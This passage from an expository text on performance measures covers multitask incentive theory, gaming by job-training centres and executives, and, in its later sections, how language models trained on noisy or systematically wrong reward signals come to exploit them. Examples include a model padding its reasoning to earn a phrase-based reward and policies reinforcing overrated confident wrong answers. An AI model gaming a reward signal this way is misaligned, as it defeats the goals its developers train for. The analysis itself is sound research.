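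The prediction did worse outside executive pay. In all three studies of sharecropping that Prendergast lists, farmers kept a larger share of the crop where profits or yields varied more, contrary to what Higgs had found in the American South. A chain of shops or restaurants can pay a manager something close to a salary or sell the outlet to a franchisee, whose income depends heavily on the outlet's results. Three of five studies found more franchising in riskier settings, and two found no relationship. Other studies, on jobs ranging from sales to gold mining, showed no clear pattern.

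Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty affects who makes the decisions. He describes a company with construction projects in Canada and Armenia. In Canada it knows how to do business, so head office makes most decisions, checks what the project manager does, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it does not know what the manager ought to be doing, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profits, which gives the riskier project the stronger incentive.

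In a simple version of his model, everyone is risk-neutral and there are two possible tasks with uncertain returns. Both look the same to head office, which can only pick one at random and pay the manager to work hard on it. The manager can see which will turn out better but may prefer the other, and will reliably pick the better one only if pay depends on output. If the returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, the better one exceeds that mean by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. The company therefore gains more from letting the manager choose as σ rises, and once σ is large enough, the gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring output.

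Here σ describes how much the value of a given action varies from one situation to another, whereas σ² in the one-task model described errors in the measure. Baker's 1992 model already separates the two. In that model, a larger σ_V, which is the spread in how much extra effort adds to value, raises the best piece rate as long as the measure tends to reward effort when effort is most valuable. A study that compares pay across industries by how much profits or share prices fluctuate conflates the two kinds of uncertainty.

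The explanation depends on profit being no more distorted a measure in riskier settings. A project manager who gets private benefits from a failing project can doctor its accounts to keep it going. If that is easier in Armenia than in Canada, profit is a more distorted measure there, and Prendergast shows that riskier settings can then have weaker incentives. He therefore expects the positive relationship between risk and incentives only in work with good measures of output, such as farming and franchising, the two areas where the studies found it most often.

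The studies undermine the idea that one can predict the strength of incentives from risk alone, but they do not show that noise does little harm. A company may accept a high cost of risk in Armenia because it gains even more from the manager's knowledge, and researchers rarely observe how much discretion a job involves. Their measures of risk may also be crude. Prendergast mentions a study by Ackerberg and Botticini that took account of how farmers and contracts are matched. It found that wealthier farmers, who can better bear a bad harvest, were more likely to rent their land outright, as the classic theory predicts.

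### Why a correlation in past data misleads

A bad measure can look good in past data if something else moves both it and the goal, as the local economy moved the regional manager's sales and profit. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price, which both rise and fall with the business cycle. But only the share price reflects investments that pay off later, so a bonus based on earnings would lead managers to neglect those investments.

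In an extreme version, the manager can either develop new products, which adds to value but not to this year's earnings, or bring forward sales from next year, which adds to earnings but not to value. Then d = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and the angle between them is 90 degrees. Suppose value and earnings share a shock with variance 9, and each also has an independent shock with variance 1. If the manager's effort stays the same from year to year, the correlation between value and earnings is 9/10, which most people would take as a sign of an excellent measure. But any positive bonus on earnings would only lead the manager to bring forward sales, which adds nothing to value.

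A measure can also be uncorrelated with value and still be undistorted. Suppose that d and y are both (1, 1), but that value and the measure are subject to unrelated shocks. Under steady effort, the correlation between value and the measure is zero. The angle between d and y is also zero, so a contract on this measure would achieve the first-best with a risk-neutral manager.

Both results follow because, in the model, a contract with the same b produces the same effort each year. All the movement in past figures therefore comes from shocks, and the correlation contains no information about d or y. Real effort varies, so a past correlation will usually contain some information about them, but the principal can't tell how much from the correlation alone. The principal needs to know how value and the measure change when the agent works differently.

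Kaarbøe and Olsen recount that Baker's 2002 paper discusses a school system that tests its pupils but does not use the scores to set teachers' pay. The scores may be quite informative about learning, but once pay gives teachers a reason to aim for high scores, the old correlation between scores and learning no longer holds.

Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores help their careers. The agent responds to all the incentives of the job together, so the direction of their total is what matters. In some conditions, this makes the principal better off with a distorted measure. Suppose that d = (1, 1), for basic skills and curiosity, and that a teacher's reputation depends on inspiring lessons, so that without any bonus the teacher puts 0.8 units of effort into curiosity and none into skills. The school can add a bonus based on either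 a perfectly aligned measure or a test of basic skills alone. If we ignore risk, the best bonus on the aligned measure leads to effort of 0.6 on skills and 1.4 on curiosity, for a surplus of 0.84. The best bonus on the test leads to effort of 1 on skills and 0.8 on curiosity, for a surplus of 0.98. The test does better because it adds effort only on skills, which reputation doesn't reward, while the aligned measure adds the same effort to both and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

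### Tasks that differ in difficulty

The angle between d and y also depends on the units in which we count effort. In the earlier example, d = (10, 5) and y = (5, 10), which gives cos²β = 0.64. If those values are per hour of effort and we instead count task 1 in half-hours, each unit of task 1 adds half as much to value and to the measure. Then d = (5, 5) and y = (2.5, 10), and cos²β rises to 0.74. The job and the measure are the same, so the principal's true loss does not change.

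A unit of task 1 now costs the agent less than a unit of task 2. The squared cosine gives the right answer only when the units make all tasks equally costly, an assumption that is implicit in the standard cost function, ½a·a.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, turned this into an objection to comparing measures by their angle and their noise. If the angle fully described how effort divides among tasks, and the signal-to-noise ratio |y|²/σ² fully described risk, then among measures with the same ratio the best would always point exactly along d. Schnedler proves that this holds for every d the principal might have if and only if the tasks are equally costly and independent.

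It fails, for example, when the support engineer finds answering questions four times as costly as writing guides, so that the cost of effort is ½(4a₁² + a₂²). Both tasks are still worth 1 per unit, and rσ² = |y|². A measure that weights the tasks equally, as value does, achieves 38 percent of the first-best surplus. The best measure with the same signal-to-noise ratio gives questions 0.4 times the weight of guides and achieves 44 percent.

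The unequal weights help because the engineer responds more strongly to pay for the easy task. The company gets more work for each dollar of piece rate, so it exposes the engineer to less risk for the same amount of work. In this example, distortion from the tilt reduces the surplus by about 7 percent, but the lower risk more than makes up for it. The published version, Schnedler (2008), *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, states the general result that the best measure is tilted towards what the agent finds easy.

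This objection applies only when there is noise and risk aversion as well as unequal costs. If either noise or risk aversion is absent, a measure that points along d gives the first-best however much the tasks differ in cost, because the principal can set b so that the agent's reward for every task equals its value.

Budde's repair is to build the agent's costs into the angle. His general cost function is a·Ka, where K is a table of numbers (a matrix). The entries on its diagonal give the cost of each task on its own, and the others show how work on one task affects the cost of another. The new index is

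(d·K⁻¹y)² / [(d·K⁻¹d)(y·K⁻¹y)]

K⁻¹, the inverse of K, converts rewards into effort. If the agent earns by₁ and by₂ for a unit of each task, the effort is ½bK⁻¹y. When K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that costs are equal and independent, the index is just cos²β. (Equation 9 in Budde's paper has K where the term d·K⁻¹d belongs, but the result of his worked example matches the formula above.)

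In that example, d = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1), so the measure rewards two tasks and only one is worth anything in itself. We might think of a technician who repairs machines and cleans them, for an employer who cares only about repairs. The ordinary squared cosine is ½. The cost matrix is

K = [[1, −½], [−½, 1]]

so effort costs a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂². The negative term means that each task makes the other easier, as it may be easier to repair a clean machine.

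The inverse is K⁻¹ = [[4/3, 2/3], [2/3, 4/3]], which gives d·K⁻¹y = 2, d·K⁻¹d = 4/3 and y·K⁻¹y = 4. The index is therefore 4/(16/3) = ¾. Comparing surpluses directly gives the same figure. Even an employer who cared only about repairs would want some cleaning, and the first-best is ⅔ of a unit of repairs and ⅓ of cleaning, for a surplus of ⅓. Under the measure, with no noise, the technician does half a unit of each, for a surplus of ¼, which is ¾ of the first-best. The measure rewards cleaning too much, but much of the cleaning is worth doing anyway.

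Budde describes the index as the squared cosine of the angle between first-best effort and the effort the agent chooses. This is true only if the angle is measured with u·Kv in place of the ordinary product u·v. The ordinary squared cosine between (⅔, ⅓) and (½, ½) is 0.9, which would understate the loss. With equal and independent costs, the loss was half the squared distance between actual and ideal effort. With other costs it is still a squared distance, but K determines how much a step in each direction counts. The technician does ⅙ of a unit too little of one task and ⅙ too much of the other. This combination causes an especially large loss when the tasks help each other.

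If the tasks compete instead, the same measure loses a larger share of the surplus. Suppose cleaning leaves the technician more tired for repairs, so the cost is a₁² + a₁a₂ + a₂². The employer would now want no cleaning, and the first-best surplus is ¼. Paying for both tasks yields 1/12, a third of that. The measure achieves ¾, ½ or ⅓ of the first-best surplus depending on whether the tasks help each other, are independent or compete, although d and y are the same in all three cases.

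One can also keep the ordinary cosine by redefining the tasks to be equally costly and independent. Budde shows that this is always possible, but the new tasks may have no natural meaning. In the example, one of them is cleaning more while repairing less.

Costs affect the risk factor in the same way. Budde compares a measure of repairs alone, which has a noise variance of 1, with the aligned measure of both tasks, which has a variance of 2. Their signal-to-noise ratios are equal, and a risk-neutral technician produces more surplus under the aligned measure. But if r is greater than 2, the employer does better with the distorted one. The formula should instead use the ratio y·K⁻¹y/σ², which is 4/3 for repairs alone and 2 for both tasks, so the distorted measure is effectively less noisy. Schnedler reaches the same correction independently of the angle, and proves that among measures with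 the same corrected ratio, one that points along d is again best.

With this repair, distortion depends on the agent's costs as well as on the measure and the principal's aims. Thiele's paper on abilities applies this to agents who are good at different things. If a job has two equally valuable tasks and the employer can measure only the first, without noise, the ordinary squared cosine is ½ for every agent. But an agent who finds the second task four times as costly as the first will produce 80 percent of their own first-best surplus, while one who finds the first task four times as costly as the second will produce only 20 percent of theirs.

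If the employer could measure only the second task, the figures would swap. Which measure is better therefore depends on who has the job. Thiele concludes that people doing identical work may rightly have different contracts, and that an employer who has only a poor measure can reduce the damage by hiring someone whose abilities suit that measure.

To do either, the employer needs to know the agent's costs. Schnedler considers this a serious practical limit, since agents usually know their own costs better than anyone else and have reason to misrepresent them if what they report affects their pay.

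## How distortion has been measured in organisations and experiments

To calculate the angle between value and a performance measure, a researcher needs the marginal products of effort for both, which an organisation's records don't include. Many public bodies also lack a good record of value itself, since they have no profits or share price.

Economists have studied the problem most closely in the American job-training programme under the Job Training Partnership Act. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the government measured the programme's results. More than 620 local centres decided whom to admit and how to train them. The law required the Department of Labor to judge the centres by their return on investment in human capital (people's skills), which in practice means the amount that training adds to people's earnings over their working lives,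 minus its cost.

Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training. A randomised experiment can estimate this for a group, but one that covered only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore used proxies, such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme. It set each centre a target that allowed for the local economy and the kind of people enrolled, and gave successful centres a modest budget increase.

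Evidence that centres preferred the most employable applicants, such as Cragg's comparison of states, does not by itself establish distortion, as Courty and Marschke explain in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). Those applicants might also gain the most from training. A researcher has to find out how much admitting a person adds to the measure and to value.

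### Choosing when to count

Researchers can get around the problem by looking for actions that raise the measure but cannot add to value. The centres had up to 90 days after a person's training ended to report whether they had a job. They could report people with jobs at once and delay reporting the others in the hope that they would find one. Courty and Marschke estimate that this raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent.

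People move in and out of work for many reasons that a training centre cannot control. If the centre had to report everyone on a fixed date, these movements would be noise. Because it could watch them and choose the date, it could use them to raise its reported rate, which distorted the measure. Averaging over more trainees would make the rate more precise but would not remove the 11-point gain.

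The annual target gave the centres another reason to choose dates carefully. Suppose the target is 60 percent, and by the last day of the year a centre has reported on 100 people, 66 of them with jobs. It can add 10 unemployed people and still meet the target, since 66 out of 110 is 60 percent. Its best choice is to hold any others over until next year. If only 55 of the 100 had jobs, the centre would miss the target anyway and would do best to report all its unemployed trainees now. Courty and Marschke found that centres far above or far below the target did report unemployed people sooner than centres close to it.

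If the centres had only changed dates in a file, the department could have raised the target to compensate and lost little. Courty and Marschke call such changes *accounting manipulation*. They reserve *gaming* for actions that raise the measure and also waste resources or reduce value. This is a narrower meaning than the word has in the discussion of Baker's model. Useful work done in the wrong proportions is a *marginal misallocation*.

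Their evidence suggests that the centres were gaming in this narrower sense. Training added less to earnings at centres that manipulated dates more, but badly run centres may have both manipulated dates more and trained people less effectively. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. Poor management in general would not explain why these problems were worse in June.

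### Comparing short-term results with long-term effects

*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) uses the randomised experiment to compare the proxies with an estimate of value, defined as the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 or 30 months. The 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group, which could not enter it for 18 months. The proxies were employment and hourly wages on leaving the programme, and employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later.

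Even an experiment cannot measure the effect of training on a particular person, because each person is in only one of the two groups. Heckman and colleagues therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, time since their last job and receipt of welfare. They estimated the average effect for each subgroup by comparing its treated and control members. They then scaled up the estimates because about 40 percent of the people offered training never took part.

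The researchers found no tendency for subgroups with better short-term results to gain more from the programme, as they would have if the proxies had pointed in the right direction. In some cases, the subgroups with better results gained less. An earlier version, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), describes the proxies as "weakly, and sometimes perversely, related" to long-run effects.

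In Baker's two-state example, a measure with a correlation of −1 could still be useful because it got the agent to work. Choosing trainees is different if a centre has a fixed number of places, because admitting one applicant means turning away another, so only the differences between applicants matter. If the proxy is uncorrelated with the gain from training, it doesn't help the centre choose whom to admit.

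Heckman and colleagues tried a second method, which assumes that training does not change how people rank by earnings. The effect on the median person, for example, is then the difference between median earnings in the two groups. Among women, the estimated effect over 18 months was zero for the lowest-earning fifth, who earned nothing with or without training, around $800 for most of the others, and higher still for the top tenth. The estimates for men were less precise and showed little relationship between earnings and gains.

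The proxies were therefore poor measures of value, but admitting the most employable people seems to have done little harm and may even have helped slightly. The experiment covered only centres that volunteered, and these comparisons are about whom the centres admitted, not how well they trained people.

A change in the early 1990s provides evidence on how performance measures affected the type of training that centres offered. The department began to measure employment and earnings three months after people left, and it dropped a measure of cost because officials believed that it discouraged longer training. In a 2002 study summarised in Heckman and colleagues' volume, Marschke found that the later measurement date seemed to encourage training with larger long-term benefits. But dropping the cost measure led centres to offer more vocational training in classrooms, which was the longest and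 most expensive of the main types and added least to earnings. This suggests that the cost measure had been improving centres' choice of training.

Courty and Marschke see a cycle in the programme's history in which the department introduced a measure, the centres learned how to raise it, and the department revised it. Managers knew from daily work which actions would change a measure, but its designers found out only afterwards.

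### The before-and-after test

In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) proposed a test that does not require the researcher to identify the agents' actions in advance. The researcher estimates the association between the measure and value while the measure carries no reward, and again once it does, using either a correlation or the slope from a regression of value on the measure. A fall in the association suggests that agents have turned to actions that raise the measure without a matching rise in value.

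Suppose that training quality has a variance of 4 across centres, and that value and the measure each equal quality plus an independent shock with variance 1. Their covariance is then 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Once the measure is rewarded, centres also start to manipulate dates, which adds to the measure an amount that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 4 across centres. The covariance remains 4, but the variance of the measure rises from 5 to 9, and the correlation falls to 0.60.

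If manipulation also takes up staff time, so that each unit it adds to the measure reduces value by half a unit, the covariance falls to 2 and the correlation to 0.27. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014) uses this reasoning in a second part of the test. A fall in the correlation indicates distortion of some kind, while a fall in the covariance indicates gaming in the narrow sense, provided that overall incentives have not weakened. Weaker incentives might also lower the covariance, because people would do less of the useful work that raises both value and the measure.

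The example also shows that the test can miss distortion or indicate it where there is none. If every centre manipulated dates to the same extent, the measure would rise by the same amount everywhere and the correlation would not change. If the reward instead led weak centres to improve until the variance of quality fell from 4 to 1, the correlation would drop to 0.5 and the covariance to 1, even though the centres had done what the government wanted.

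For the same reason, the size of a fall cannot by itself be converted into an angle. The fall depends both on how far the measure's direction is from value's and on how much agents differ in their opportunities to manipulate the measure.

Courty and Marschke applied the test when the job-training programme introduced its three-month measures. They report evidence consistent with distortion, though Sloof and van Praag describe it as weak support. Such measures could distort effort because centres could offer quick help, such as a transport allowance, to keep someone in a job until the follow-up date, using resources that might have gone into lasting skills.

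### Executive bonuses and Economic Value Added

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to large American companies. They studied *residual income*, which is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the company uses. A company with a profit of $15 million and $100 million of capital, charged at 10 percent, has a residual income of $5 million. The charge is meant to discourage managers from expanding with capital that could earn more elsewhere. The consulting firm Stern Stewart sold a version called Economic Value Added (EVA), which many companies adopted for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s.

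Sloof and van Praag found 67 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange that had adopted economic value added (EVA) and had usable records. At 71 percent of them, EVA was the only measure in the short-term bonus plan. The researchers used shareholders' total return relative to other companies as a proxy for value. They correlated this with the annual change in EVA, which they approximated from published accounts, over the eight or ten years before adoption and again for the period afterwards.

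Companies decide for themselves whether to adopt EVA, which complicates the comparison. Before adoption, the correlation averaged 0.30 at adopting companies and 0.01 at others of similar size in the same industry. The measure's variability did not differ significantly between the two groups. Companies were more likely to adopt EVA if it had tracked their returns well in the past, which is the criterion Baker considered misleading. Some of those high correlations were probably due to luck and would have fallen whatever the managers did.

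To allow for this, Sloof and van Praag also compared the adopters with companies that had similar correlations beforehand but did not adopt EVA. The results over eight years were as follows.

| Companies compared | Adopters: before, after | Non-adopters: before, after | Adopters' change minus non-adopters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry and similar size (34 pairs) | 0.295, 0.070 | 0.012, 0.104 | −0.317 |
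| Similar earlier correlation (31 pairs) | 0.232, 0.006 | 0.236, 0.173 | −0.164 |

The estimated effect is about half as large in the second comparison, so much of the first result seems to have been luck. The remaining effect is statistically significant over eight years (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test), but over ten years it shrinks to −0.093 and could easily be chance (p = 0.14). This is moderate evidence that tying executives' pay to EVA changed their behaviour in ways that raised EVA more than shareholders' returns.

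The evidence of gaming is weaker. In the second comparison, the covariance at adopting companies fell from 0.7 to −0.1 over eight years, but this change was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant mainly because the covariance at the other companies rose from 2.7 to 5.8. Sloof and van Praag's conclusion that executives gamed EVA therefore depends on the assumption that the covariance at adopting companies would have risen similarly if they had kept their old bonus plans.

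In an earlier study, Wallace found that companies that adopted measures of this kind sold more assets, reduced new investment and used their remaining assets more intensively. These executives may have done the same. Owners might welcome some of this, since the capital charge is meant to discourage wasteful investment. But a bonus based on one year's EVA, like one based on earnings, also discourages investments that pay off later, and it is hard to tell from the accounts which kind a company has cut.

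EVA may still be less distorted than the alternatives, and Sloof and van Praag do not conclude that companies should avoid it. Their test also does not compare the cost of distortion with the cost of noise. Even before adoption, changes in EVA had a correlation of 0.30 with relative returns, so they accounted for only about 9 percent of the variance in those returns. Some of the rest was noise, but the cost of that noise depends on how much the executives disliked risk, which the correlations do not measure.

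### Precise targets and balanced contracts

At Jobcentre Plus, the British public employment agency, noise in measuring quality seems to have made distortion worse. Heckman and colleagues' volume describes a study by Burgess and co-authors of a pilot scheme that paid teams bonuses for meeting five targets. The scheme increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on quality, which the agency measured less precisely. This is consistent with staff concentrating on the work that was easiest to verify. If they did, measuring quality more precisely might have improved the balance between tasks as well as reducing risk.

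In 1996–97, Chicago introduced an accountability policy for its public schools that gave less weight to science and social studies than to mathematics and reading. Jacob found that achievement in mathematics and reading then rose sharply, but teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies and placed more pupils in special education. The measured gains do not show whether pupils were better off overall, because that also depends on the value of the teaching they lost.

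Gibbs and co-authors studied the contracts that employers gave managers at car dealerships. They found that employers put less weight on a measure if it discouraged cooperation or encouraged managers to focus on the short term. Employers also combined measures that covered one another's gaps, and added bonuses based on a superior's judgment. These choices match the theory's predictions that distortion should lower the piece rate and that a second measure can improve the balance of effort. The contracts show that employers take distortion into account, but they don't show how much surplus employers still lose because of it.

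## From incentive contract to training update: noise and distortion in a reward signal

When a developer trains a language model on a proxy reward, the change in the policy corresponds to the agent's effort, the average proxy reward to the performance measure, and the average ground-truth reward to value. The gradient of each average lists how much that average would rise with a small increase in each of the model's parameters. These gradients correspond to the marginal products of the support engineer's tasks, the proxy's gradient to y and the ground-truth gradient to d. Training moves the parameters along the proxy's gradient, as the engineer's effort followed y, and the size of the update corresponds to the piece rate.

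Other parts of the contract have no counterpart in training. A model in training earns no wage and has no other job to go to, so there is no salary to set. It also has no aversion to uncertain income, which is the only reason noise is harmful in the one-task model. Noise in a reward instead increases computing time, because training needs more samples to find the same direction. The cost of effort is different too. An engineer finds work tiring regardless of what the employer thinks, whereas in training the equivalent is usually a penalty for changing the policy, which the developer chooses.

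### The change in ground-truth reward

Let θ stand for the parameters, and J_proxy and J_true for the average proxy and ground-truth rewards. The symbol ∇ means "the gradient of". A small change Δθ in the parameters then changes the ground-truth reward by about

∇J_true·Δθ

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse training as a continuous movement along the gradient of the expected proxy reward. One short step of this kind is Δθ = η∇J_proxy, where η is the step size, and it changes the ground-truth reward by

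η ∇J_true·∇J_proxy

This is positive if the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the same condition that made a positive piece rate worthwhile for the engineer. A smaller angle means the gradients are better aligned.

A language model has billions of parameters, so it helps to restate the result in terms of outputs. Take a single prompt, and suppose that training multiplies the probability of each output y by 1 + δ(y). The probabilities must still add up to one, so δ averages zero over the policy's outputs. If δ is k times the proxy advantage, the ground-truth reward changes by

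k E[A_proxy A_true] = k Cov(r_proxy, r_true)

The average and the covariance both weight each output by how often the policy produces it, so a reply that the reward model greatly overrates does little harm as long as the policy almost never writes it.

The four replies that a reward model scored 1, 2, 3 and 6 had advantages of −2, −1, 0 and +3. Suppose they are the only possible replies and are equally likely. If a better grader would score them 1, 4, 5 and 6, their ground-truth advantages are −3, 0, 1 and 2, and the covariance between the two sets of advantages is 3. If the last reply deserves only a 2, the ground-truth advantages become −2, 1, 2 and −1, and the covariance is zero, because overrating that one reply cancels what training would have gained from the other scores.

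Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measure alignment by the correlation between proxy and expert advantages, averaged over prompts.

### Baker's result for a small step

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of the distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π′ and an old one π, it is

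KL(π′‖π) = Σ π′(y) log[π′(y)/π(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs. If a policy that gives two answers equally often shifts to 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.020. If it shifts to 70 and 30 percent, it is 0.082. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence, just as doubling effort quadrupled a cost of e²/2.

The standard training objective is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. Here β is the weight on the penalty, as is usual in machine learning, not the angle between d and y. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this objective, and so does *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), which studies reward models that developers keep retraining on the policy's outputs.

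What follows is our own small-step calculation, not a result from Baker or from these papers. For small changes, the KL divergence is about ½E[δ²]. If the developer multiplies the proxy reward by b, training chooses δ to maximise

bE[δA_proxy] − ½βE[δ²]

and the solution is δ = (b/β)A_proxy, the counterpart of the engineer's a = by. The resulting gain in ground-truth reward, minus the penalty, is

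(b/β)Cov(r_proxy, r_true) − (b²/2β)Var(r_proxy)

This is largest when

b = Cov(r_proxy, r_true) / Var(r_proxy)

and the net gain is then ρ²σ²_true/(2β), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ_true is the standard deviation of the ground-truth reward. Training on the ground-truth reward itself would gain σ²_true/(2β). So a proxy achieves a fraction ρ² of the best possible gain, and ρ² plays the part that the squared cosine played in the contract. In the example with a covariance of 3, both variances are 3.5, so ρ² is 0.73. With the overrated reply, it is zero.

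The correlation replaces the cosine because making one output more likely makes others less likely, just as a training centre with a fixed number of places had to turn away one applicant to admit another. In Baker's two-state example, the measure was worth paying for despite a correlation of −1. If those states were two replies to a prompt, the proxy would score the worse one higher, and any positive b would do harm.

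The calculation has limits beyond the size of the step. It counts the penalty as a real loss, though the penalty is at most a stand-in for the risk of producing unfamiliar outputs. It also assumes that training can adjust each output separately, but outputs in a real model share parameters, so reinforcing one reply makes similar replies more likely too. A plain gradient step, without the penalty, also gives extra weight to outputs that are already common.

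### Rewards with random errors

Suppose a grader adds an independent error with mean zero to each score. The error averages out over repeated scores, so it does not change the expected update. The estimated direction will be poor with few samples, but collecting more samples improves it, much as an employer could average more ratings.

For mathematics and code, developers often use a *verifier*, a program or model that marks each output right (1) or wrong (0). Let a be the fraction of wrong outputs that it accepts and c the fraction of right outputs that it rejects. If these rates depend only on whether the output is right,

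expected reward = a + (1 − a − c) × true reward

With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, right outputs receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. The constant a drops out of the advantages, so the direction of training is unchanged while a + c is below 1, but the signal is weaker. The signal vanishes when a + c = 1 and reverses when a + c is above 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They flipped the verdicts of an accurate checker at random and ran each setting five times. The model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training. The results after 1,410 training steps were as follows.

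| Wrong outputs accepted (a) | Right outputs rejected (c) | 1 − a − c | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains are roughly proportional to 1 − a − c. This would happen if noise slowed learning and the runs ended before the slower ones could catch up. The collapse in the last row is much larger than we would expect from a signal of −0.1. Rad and colleagues mention that reply length may contribute, because a failing model may write longer replies, and replies that run over the length limit count as wrong.

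Accepting wrong outputs did more damage than rejecting right ones at the same value of 1 − a − c. The training method may be part of the reason. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the model is mostly wrong, a verifier that never accepts a wrong output gives nearly every output a reward of zero, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal. Rad and colleagues' formula gives a signal more than twice as strong at the start of training when the verifier rejects 70% of right outputs (c = 0.7) as when it accepts 70% of wrong ones (a = 0.7). Their theory predicts the reverse order late in training.

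The theory also predicts that, without a KL penalty, the model will eventually reach full accuracy whenever 1 − a − c is positive, provided it sometimes solves the problem at the start. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a penalty, the model settles at a strictly lower accuracy than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model as strongly as before, but the noisy reward pulls it toward correct answers less strongly. A developer who knows the error rates can compensate, which in the small-step formula means raising b. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the rates and correct the advantages, which raised accuracy with real reward models by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

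### Errors that look random but repeat

The formula for random flips assumes that the verifier has one error rate for all wrong outputs and one for all right outputs. If these rates vary only between prompts, the update from each prompt still points in the right direction, and prompts with more reliable checks get more weight. The direction changes if the rates vary among the wrong outputs to the same prompt, or among the right ones.

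Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half of the time, gives a hesitant wrong answer a quarter of the time and gives a confident wrong answer the remaining quarter. Verifier A accepts every correct answer and a random half of the wrong ones. Verifier B accepts every correct answer and every confident wrong one, but rejects the hesitant wrong ones. Both have a = 0.5 and c = 0, so an auditor could not distinguish them by their error rates. The covariance between reward and correctness is also 0.125 for both.

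But ρ² is 1 for verifier A, once we average over its random flips, and only 1/3 for verifier B. Under B, part of every update moves probability from hesitant wrong answers to confident wrong ones, which increases the KL penalty without improving accuracy. Training can continue under A until the wrong answers are gone, but under B it stops once the hesitant ones are gone, because every remaining answer earns a 1. B then accepts every wrong answer the policy gives, even though its rule has not changed. Correct answers were twice as common as confident wrong ones at the start, and equal rewards preserve that ratio, so accuracy levels off at two thirds.

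A fixed reward model resembles verifier B. It gives the same output the same score each time (or the same average score, if its verdicts vary), and it tends to give similar outputs similar scores. Training repeatedly samples such outputs and makes the overrated ones more common. An auditor who compares the model's scores with an expert's on a thousand outputs may still see no pattern in the errors and call them noise.

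Baker's agent could game the measure because it saw the state before choosing how hard to work. A policy starts without this knowledge but can acquire it through training updates. An error that looks like noise in a single sample can then act as distortion over a whole training run, and sampling more outputs will not average it away.

A policy can learn from a repeated reward error only if the error accompanies a feature that the policy can reproduce, and the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

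### Training with randomly flipped rewards

Several experiments with random errors found surprisingly little harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and inverted all the rewards on a random 40 percent of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Training failed when they inverted the rewards on 50 percent of questions, where the reward carries no information.

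This result is better than the formula would suggest, since a 40 percent flip rate leaves only a fifth of the signal. Lv and colleagues think that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". This proxy helped at first, and accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent. Accuracy later fell because the model learned to keep reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the answer.

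Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared ways of flipping rewards on Python problems. Inverting all the rewards in a group of outputs together, with probability p, reverses the sign of the group's advantages, so on average they are (1 − 2p) times the clean ones. For Qwen3 8B, flip rates of up to 20 percent lowered performance by less than one point on average. With only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the 95 percent interval at 20 percent still includes a loss of 2.9 points.

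Flipping the rewards of individual outputs did more harm. At a rate of 10 percent, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 under clean rewards and 0.891 when whole groups flipped. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all eight outputs in a group are right, their advantages are zero, and they stay zero when the whole group flips. If only one output's reward flips, that correct output gets an advantage of −2.6.

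These flips are new each time a question comes up, and Plesner and colleagues warn that the flips do not represent a verifier's lasting blind spots. When they replaced the program's tests with a language model's predictions of the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The weaker judge made more errors and probably also different ones, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the number of errors and how much from their pattern.

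### Training with systematically wrong verifiers

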